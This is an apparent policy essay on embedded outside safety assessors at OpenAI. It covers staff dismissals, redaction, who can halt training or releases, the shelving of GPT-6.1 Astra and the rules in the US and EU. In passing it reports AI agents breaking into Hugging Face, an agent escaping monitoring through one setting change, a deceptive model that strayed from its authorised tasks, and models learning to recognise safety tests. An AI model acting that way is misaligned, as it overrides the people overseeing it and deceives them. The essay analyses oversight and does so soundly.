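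Korbak, METR's contact during the Hugging Face investigation, made that connection. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR.

Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. In their joint letter, the three researchers said he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

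In the letter, published on 8 October, the three denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns to The Information about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has published neither its investigation nor the material it says the researchers mishandled. It may have legal reasons for saying little about former employees, and somebody can break a confidentiality rule with good intentions. But vague allegations are hard to rebut, and if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed him over conversations it had assigned him to have.

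The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside assessors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which became an embedded assessor in November. The access was narrower than Altman had promised, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

Whatever the truth about the three, the episode will affect what other employees tell assessors. An employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to say less. If five people know about a problem and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning it to an assessor, the chance that nobody does is about 3 per cent (0.5⁵). If caution lowers each person's chance to 10 per cent, the chance that nobody mentions it rises to about 59 per cent (0.9⁵).

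Attestation may add to the caution. A request for confirmation shows OpenAI that somebody has talked, and if only three of the employees approved to meet assessors work on the monitor in question, OpenAI could easily guess who. Reuters reported that the companies and assessors were also discussing having company employees observe embedded teams as they worked. That might prevent leaks, but few people would raise an awkward matter in front of a colleague sent to watch.

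OpenAI could reduce the problem by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules in good faith. Transluce's published terms cover its own rights in some detail but don't mention protection for employees. Clear rules would also make it much easier for OpenAI to show that somebody had broken them.

### Which secrets deserve protection

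Security is the strongest reason to keep a flaw secret before it is fixed. METR's discovery that changing one setting let an agent at Anthropic escape monitoring would have helped an attacker while the gap remained open. After a flaw is fixed, the case for hiding the details is much weaker. A company that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely also has less reason to fix it quickly.

The danger of misuse can justify keeping some details secret permanently. If a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon, an assessor can report how often its safeguards failed and what kind of help it gave without publishing the instructions. Transluce may also withhold some of the prompts it used in an attack, so that it can check whether the developer has fixed the general weakness or only blocked the published examples. Its policy allows redaction of personal information too.

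Trade secrets are much harder to handle. Anthropic cites details of its computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and a rival that learned them could well build more powerful models sooner. But an assessor may need the same details to show whether training rewarded subversion. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

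One compromise, publishing the conclusion but keeping the evidence secret, works badly when competent people could interpret the evidence differently. OpenAI and the outside investigators disagreed about why agents had broken into Hugging Face, and readers can weigh the two explanations because the investigators published a detailed report. If each had published only a conclusion, readers would have had to decide which side to trust.

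It would help if a second assessor, bound by the same confidentiality rules, examined the redacted evidence and said publicly whether it supported the conclusion. The company would reveal nothing new to its rivals, and the public would no longer have to rely on one team's judgement. The report could also give the reason for each cut, so that readers would know whether it removed hazardous biological information or a commercial secret.

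Redactions could expire as well. OpenAI's excerpts from 2025 already limit the confidentiality of some information to two years, but they exempt trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. A company could instead have to justify each commercial redaction again after six months or a year. By then, many training methods will have lost much of their value to competitors, but the evidence could still help people judge the company's next model.

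## Whether anything obliges the companies to act on findings

Whether OpenAI can ignore an assessor's findings depends on which of three powers the assessor has. The weakest is the power to inform, which means giving findings to the company, its board or the public. OpenAI could let an assessor with only this power publish a damaging report in full and still carry on as before. An assessor with the power to delay could hold up the next step until somebody had answered the findings. One with the power to stop could end a training run or block a release even if OpenAI's executives disagreed.

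OpenAI's embedded assessors have the power to inform. Nothing in the published terms gives them either of the others.

### Who can stop a run or a release at OpenAI

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that outside assessments help to "inform" its deployment decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, treats outside evaluations as extra evidence when OpenAI judges whether a model has reached a risk threshold. OpenAI calls that judgement "holistic", so a bad result from an assessor has no fixed weight.

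Everyone with power over a release is inside OpenAI's own structure. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

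The committee's authority gained a firmer basis in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure. Under Delaware's statement, the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's directors must also consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

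| | Inform | Delay or stop a release | Stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Yes | No | No |
| Safety Advisory Group | Yes, by recommendation | No, leadership can overrule it | No power published |
| Heads of research and safety, chief scientist | Yes | As part of leadership | Yes, any one of them, under the September guidelines |
| Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Yes | No explicit power published |

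A finding is therefore most likely to have an effect if it reaches the committee or one of the executives with a veto. Transluce is best placed to do this because it can go to the committee directly. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who can repair a fault but can't veto a run.

Assessors can also put pressure on a company by publishing their findings or refusing to give an opinion, but that may not be enough. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6 even though Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of it.

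### How findings enter the stage reviews

OpenAI says a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The best short account of these reviews is 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), which summarises the document OpenAI published on 18 November.

The first review comes before staff can use a model outside its research sandbox. OpenAI considers that step a large change in risk because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. Staff test the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. They check for specific failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, and replay recorded coding sessions to see how the model tends to behave.

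The second review comes before public release. Staff run more safety tests, attack the model with automated tools and look again at the alerts it set off during internal use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. OpenAI says it may halt training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short in either review. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, but there is no indication in the summary that it checks all of them.

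Outside testing appears in that summary only at the second review, as it did before the September plan. OpenAI published the document two days after announcing its embedded assessors, so it may not have worked out yet how their findings will count. But the first review matters most for the risks the assessors are there to study, and an assessor who had watched a model in training would be well placed to contribute to it.

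Apollo's findings could also come too late, because its project lasts four months and OpenAI can replace a model in less time. If Apollo saved its conclusions for its reports, the model could have passed both reviews by then. Apollo can presumably raise a problem with OpenAI's staff as soon as it finds one, but that does not establish whether they must respond.

GovAI recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. More relevant here, it wants companies to set up clear ways to escalate serious findings. OpenAI already has a precedent in its internal dissent reports, which training teams must answer. It could give assessors the same right to a reply and delay the next review until the team has answered in writing.

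A short delay of this kind can be worth its cost even when the assessor is probably wrong. In an invented case, pausing a run costs $5 million a day, so a seven-day hold costs $35 million. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the assessor has found a real route to a loss of $1 billion, one of the levels at which OpenAI's governance framework counts harm as severe, and that the hold would prevent it. The expected saving is

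0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million

At 2 per cent the saving would be only $20 million, and the hold wouldn't be worth it. The case for letting an assessor stop a run outright is weaker, because a mistake would cost far more and the assessor usually knows less about the system than the people who built it. That power would also make the assessor partly responsible for the company's decisions, which could make it harder for the assessor to judge them independently.

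### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

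OpenAI gave up a planned release of a flagship model because of its own tests, though no assessor had the power to demand this and no law clearly required it. This is good evidence that OpenAI's internal reviews can stop something commercially important. It also counts against the view that a company will always find a reason to release a model it has paid to train.

It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI behaves without outside pressure, because OpenAI was under a great deal of it that September. The Hugging Face breach was recent, other researchers were finding traces of OpenAI's agents on outside websites, and OpenAI was in the middle of its second training pause. A deceptive new model would have been unusually embarrassing. The same test results might have led to a different decision in a quieter month, or if a rival had been about to release something better.

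The delay also turned out to be moderate. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it went without a new Astra model for about a month past its original date. A company may accept a delay of that length and still be unwilling to abandon a model for good.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case also doesn't show how often OpenAI refuses to release a model. The public knows about it because OpenAI shelved the model and a newspaper found out. If OpenAI had released another model after similar results, outsiders might have seen only a favourable passage in a system card.

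OpenAI restarted its tests after the July breach, whose significance its leaders hadn't grasped. By contrast, the bad results in September concerned a release, which already had a review and a senior person responsible for safety. On this limited record, OpenAI seems to act on bad results when they reach a formal decision in a form its leaders recognise. An assessor could help most with warnings that haven't reached such a decision.

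An assessor might still have struggled to tell the public about GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI kept it for internal use, given the limits on what Transluce can publish about such models.

### The White House accord

OpenAI presents its November programme as fulfilling a commitment it made at the White House. On 29 September, President Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the accord uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Duball calls the same agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

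Six companies signed the accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They agreed to put strong internal controls in place and to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A committee of each company's board would consider the auditors' reports.

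The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text suggests that Congress might eventually turn the steps into law. Amodei, who signed it, said on the day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

The companies later agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. The White House published them on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

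- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards. This order may not be a mistake, since an auditor could help spot gaps in the standards, but the auditor can't judge whether a company meets them until they exist. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one on time and not have a report for a year.

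Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's November programme plausibly meets the accord. It easily meets a loose reading, because OpenAI has brought in credible outsiders, at least one of whom will report to a board committee. On a stricter reading, an auditor should assess whether the company's controls work, but nobody in the first phase is testing the sandboxes or automatic shutdowns. The accord doesn't require assessment during training, so OpenAI is doing more than it promised in that respect.

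The administration has also worked on its own way to vet models before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that companies could choose whether to take part and that the White House would keep the details private. The public can't tell what such a review would test, or whether a company could release a model that did badly.

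### The European Union

The EU has the strongest penalties, though its main rule doesn't require outside assessors. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

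Constantin contrasts Anthropic's payment to Accenture with Europe's conformity assessment system, in which bodies with no commercial stake examine products. That system covers certain high-risk uses of AI, but under Article 55, OpenAI can do the testing itself.

Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, so it can apply to training. But the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for any market, and it's doubtful how far Article 55 would apply to a model like that. OpenAI says the risk processes in its governance framework cover models it has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally.

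The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The maximum for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the Commission lacks information or suspects a systemic risk, it can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access that extends to source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model within the EU. None of OpenAI's assessors has these powers. The Commission's experts would only be able to report their findings, but the Commission could act on them by stopping sales.

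The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with Article 55. Under its safety chapter, companies that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model's systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The two main exceptions are for models at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, and for companies that have searched properly but failed to find a qualified evaluator.

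The second exception matters because there are so few assessors, and a company with demanding security rules may find that hardly any of them qualify. It's also sensible, because without it the result could be a bad assessment by whoever was available.

The code comes closer to the September plan's timing than other rules do. Signatories should run lighter evaluations at set points in a model's life, which can include during training, and should continue developing the model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But they can run these lighter evaluations themselves. The full assessment, which includes the outside evaluation, is due before the model goes on the market.

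Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The code has no fines of its own, but a company that signs and then ignores it will find it harder to show that it complies with Article 55.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though a company could report that none were and still comply.

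Under SB 53, OpenAI can't lawfully break the promises in its own framework. This gives the law more force than a duty to disclose might suggest, because OpenAI could make outside assessment binding by writing a firm commitment into the framework. So far it has written that it treats outside evaluations as additional evidence and consults experts "as available and appropriate", which would be hard to violate.

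SB 53 also requires developers to assess the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally and to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries cover much of what worries METR and Apollo, but the companies assess themselves and the public doesn't see the summaries. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

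New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments replaced that ban with disclosure duties close to California's, so New York doesn't require outside assessment either. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

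| Rule | Does it require outside assessment? | Stage | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Yes, an auditor for internal controls | None specified | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No | Mainly models on the market, including risks from their development | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with exceptions, for companies that sign | Before release | None of its own |
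| California SB 53 | No, but the company must describe any it uses | Release; company's own summaries on internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No, but with similar disclosure | Mainly release | $1 million, then $3 million |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million.

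None of these rules requires anyone outside the company to assess a model during training, so OpenAI could probably end its embedded programme without breaking the law.

### Should the law require assessment during training?

Supporters of a legal duty can point out that nobody could hold OpenAI to Altman's promise of employee-level access. A company is also most likely to cut back a voluntary programme when assessors find something serious, which is when the programme matters most.

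Competition strengthens their case, because a company that delays a model over an assessor's finding may lose customers to one that has no assessors. If every frontier developer had the same duty, acting on a bad result would put each of them at less of a disadvantage.

Opponents of a law fear that it would lock in today's methods before anyone knows whether they work. This concern came up in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a way to fully shut a large model down before they began training it, and to undergo yearly outside audits afterward. In July 2024, Anthropic objected to enforcing such rules before any harm had occurred. It argued that the science was so new that the state could easily require the wrong precautions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

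The objection still applies to much of what assessors want to study, especially scheming, because the tests for it are so uncertain. If a law named particular tests, developers would have a strong reason to train models to pass them, and models might learn to recognise them. A company could then comply every year while the tests became less and less informative.

But the objection applies mainly to laws that prescribe methods. A legislature could require companies to keep complete records of frontier training runs, let a qualified assessor examine them, and answer serious findings in writing before continuing. It could also require outsiders to check that a sandbox has no route to the internet and that a shutdown works. None of these requirements depends on a mature science of scheming. A law can leave the methods open, as the EU's does by referring to the "state of the art", although a vague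 standard makes it harder to prove that a company broke it.

The shortage of assessors is a better reason to go slowly. A duty that began next month would probably produce a lot of hurried work by people who had never seen a training run. A law could start with the largest runs and expand as more assessors became available.

OpenAI says it supports regulation. On 2 June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal framework (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) repeated the company's call for mandatory national rules, including common requirements for testing and independent assessment. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants the rules to apply only to the few laboratories developing the most capable models, and to require developers to monitor for misalignment and show that their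 safeguards work.

OpenAI would rather have Congress than the states require independent assessment, because the federal government could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. The argument is fair, since an assessor who needs access to training data shouldn't have to satisfy 50 different security regimes. It also suits OpenAI, which would like to avoid state rules while Congress decides.

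OpenAI has partly answered that suspicion by supporting state bills. Lehane endorsed California's SB 813, which would set up a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which would create registration and independence rules for AI auditors. Both had passed the legislature and were headed to the governor. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it now supported, and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

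These bills would help decide who counts as an assessor, but neither is described as requiring companies to give assessors access to training runs. Lehane's essay also leaves details of the federal rules unspecified. He wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but doesn't say at what stage assessors would be involved or whether an unfavourable finding would automatically have consequences.

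A later proposal covers consequences in more detail. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company called for a series of capability limits that laboratories could exceed only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. One measure of progress would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Unlike most tests, it can be used throughout pretraining, so a limit based partly on it could apply long before release.

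The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, which is close to what Apollo and METR are studying at OpenAI. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or what a company would have to do to pass. If the company's own staff decided whether it had passed, the check would resemble the review that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. If an independent assessor had to approve, that assessor could delay the company, which OpenAI's current assessors cannot do.
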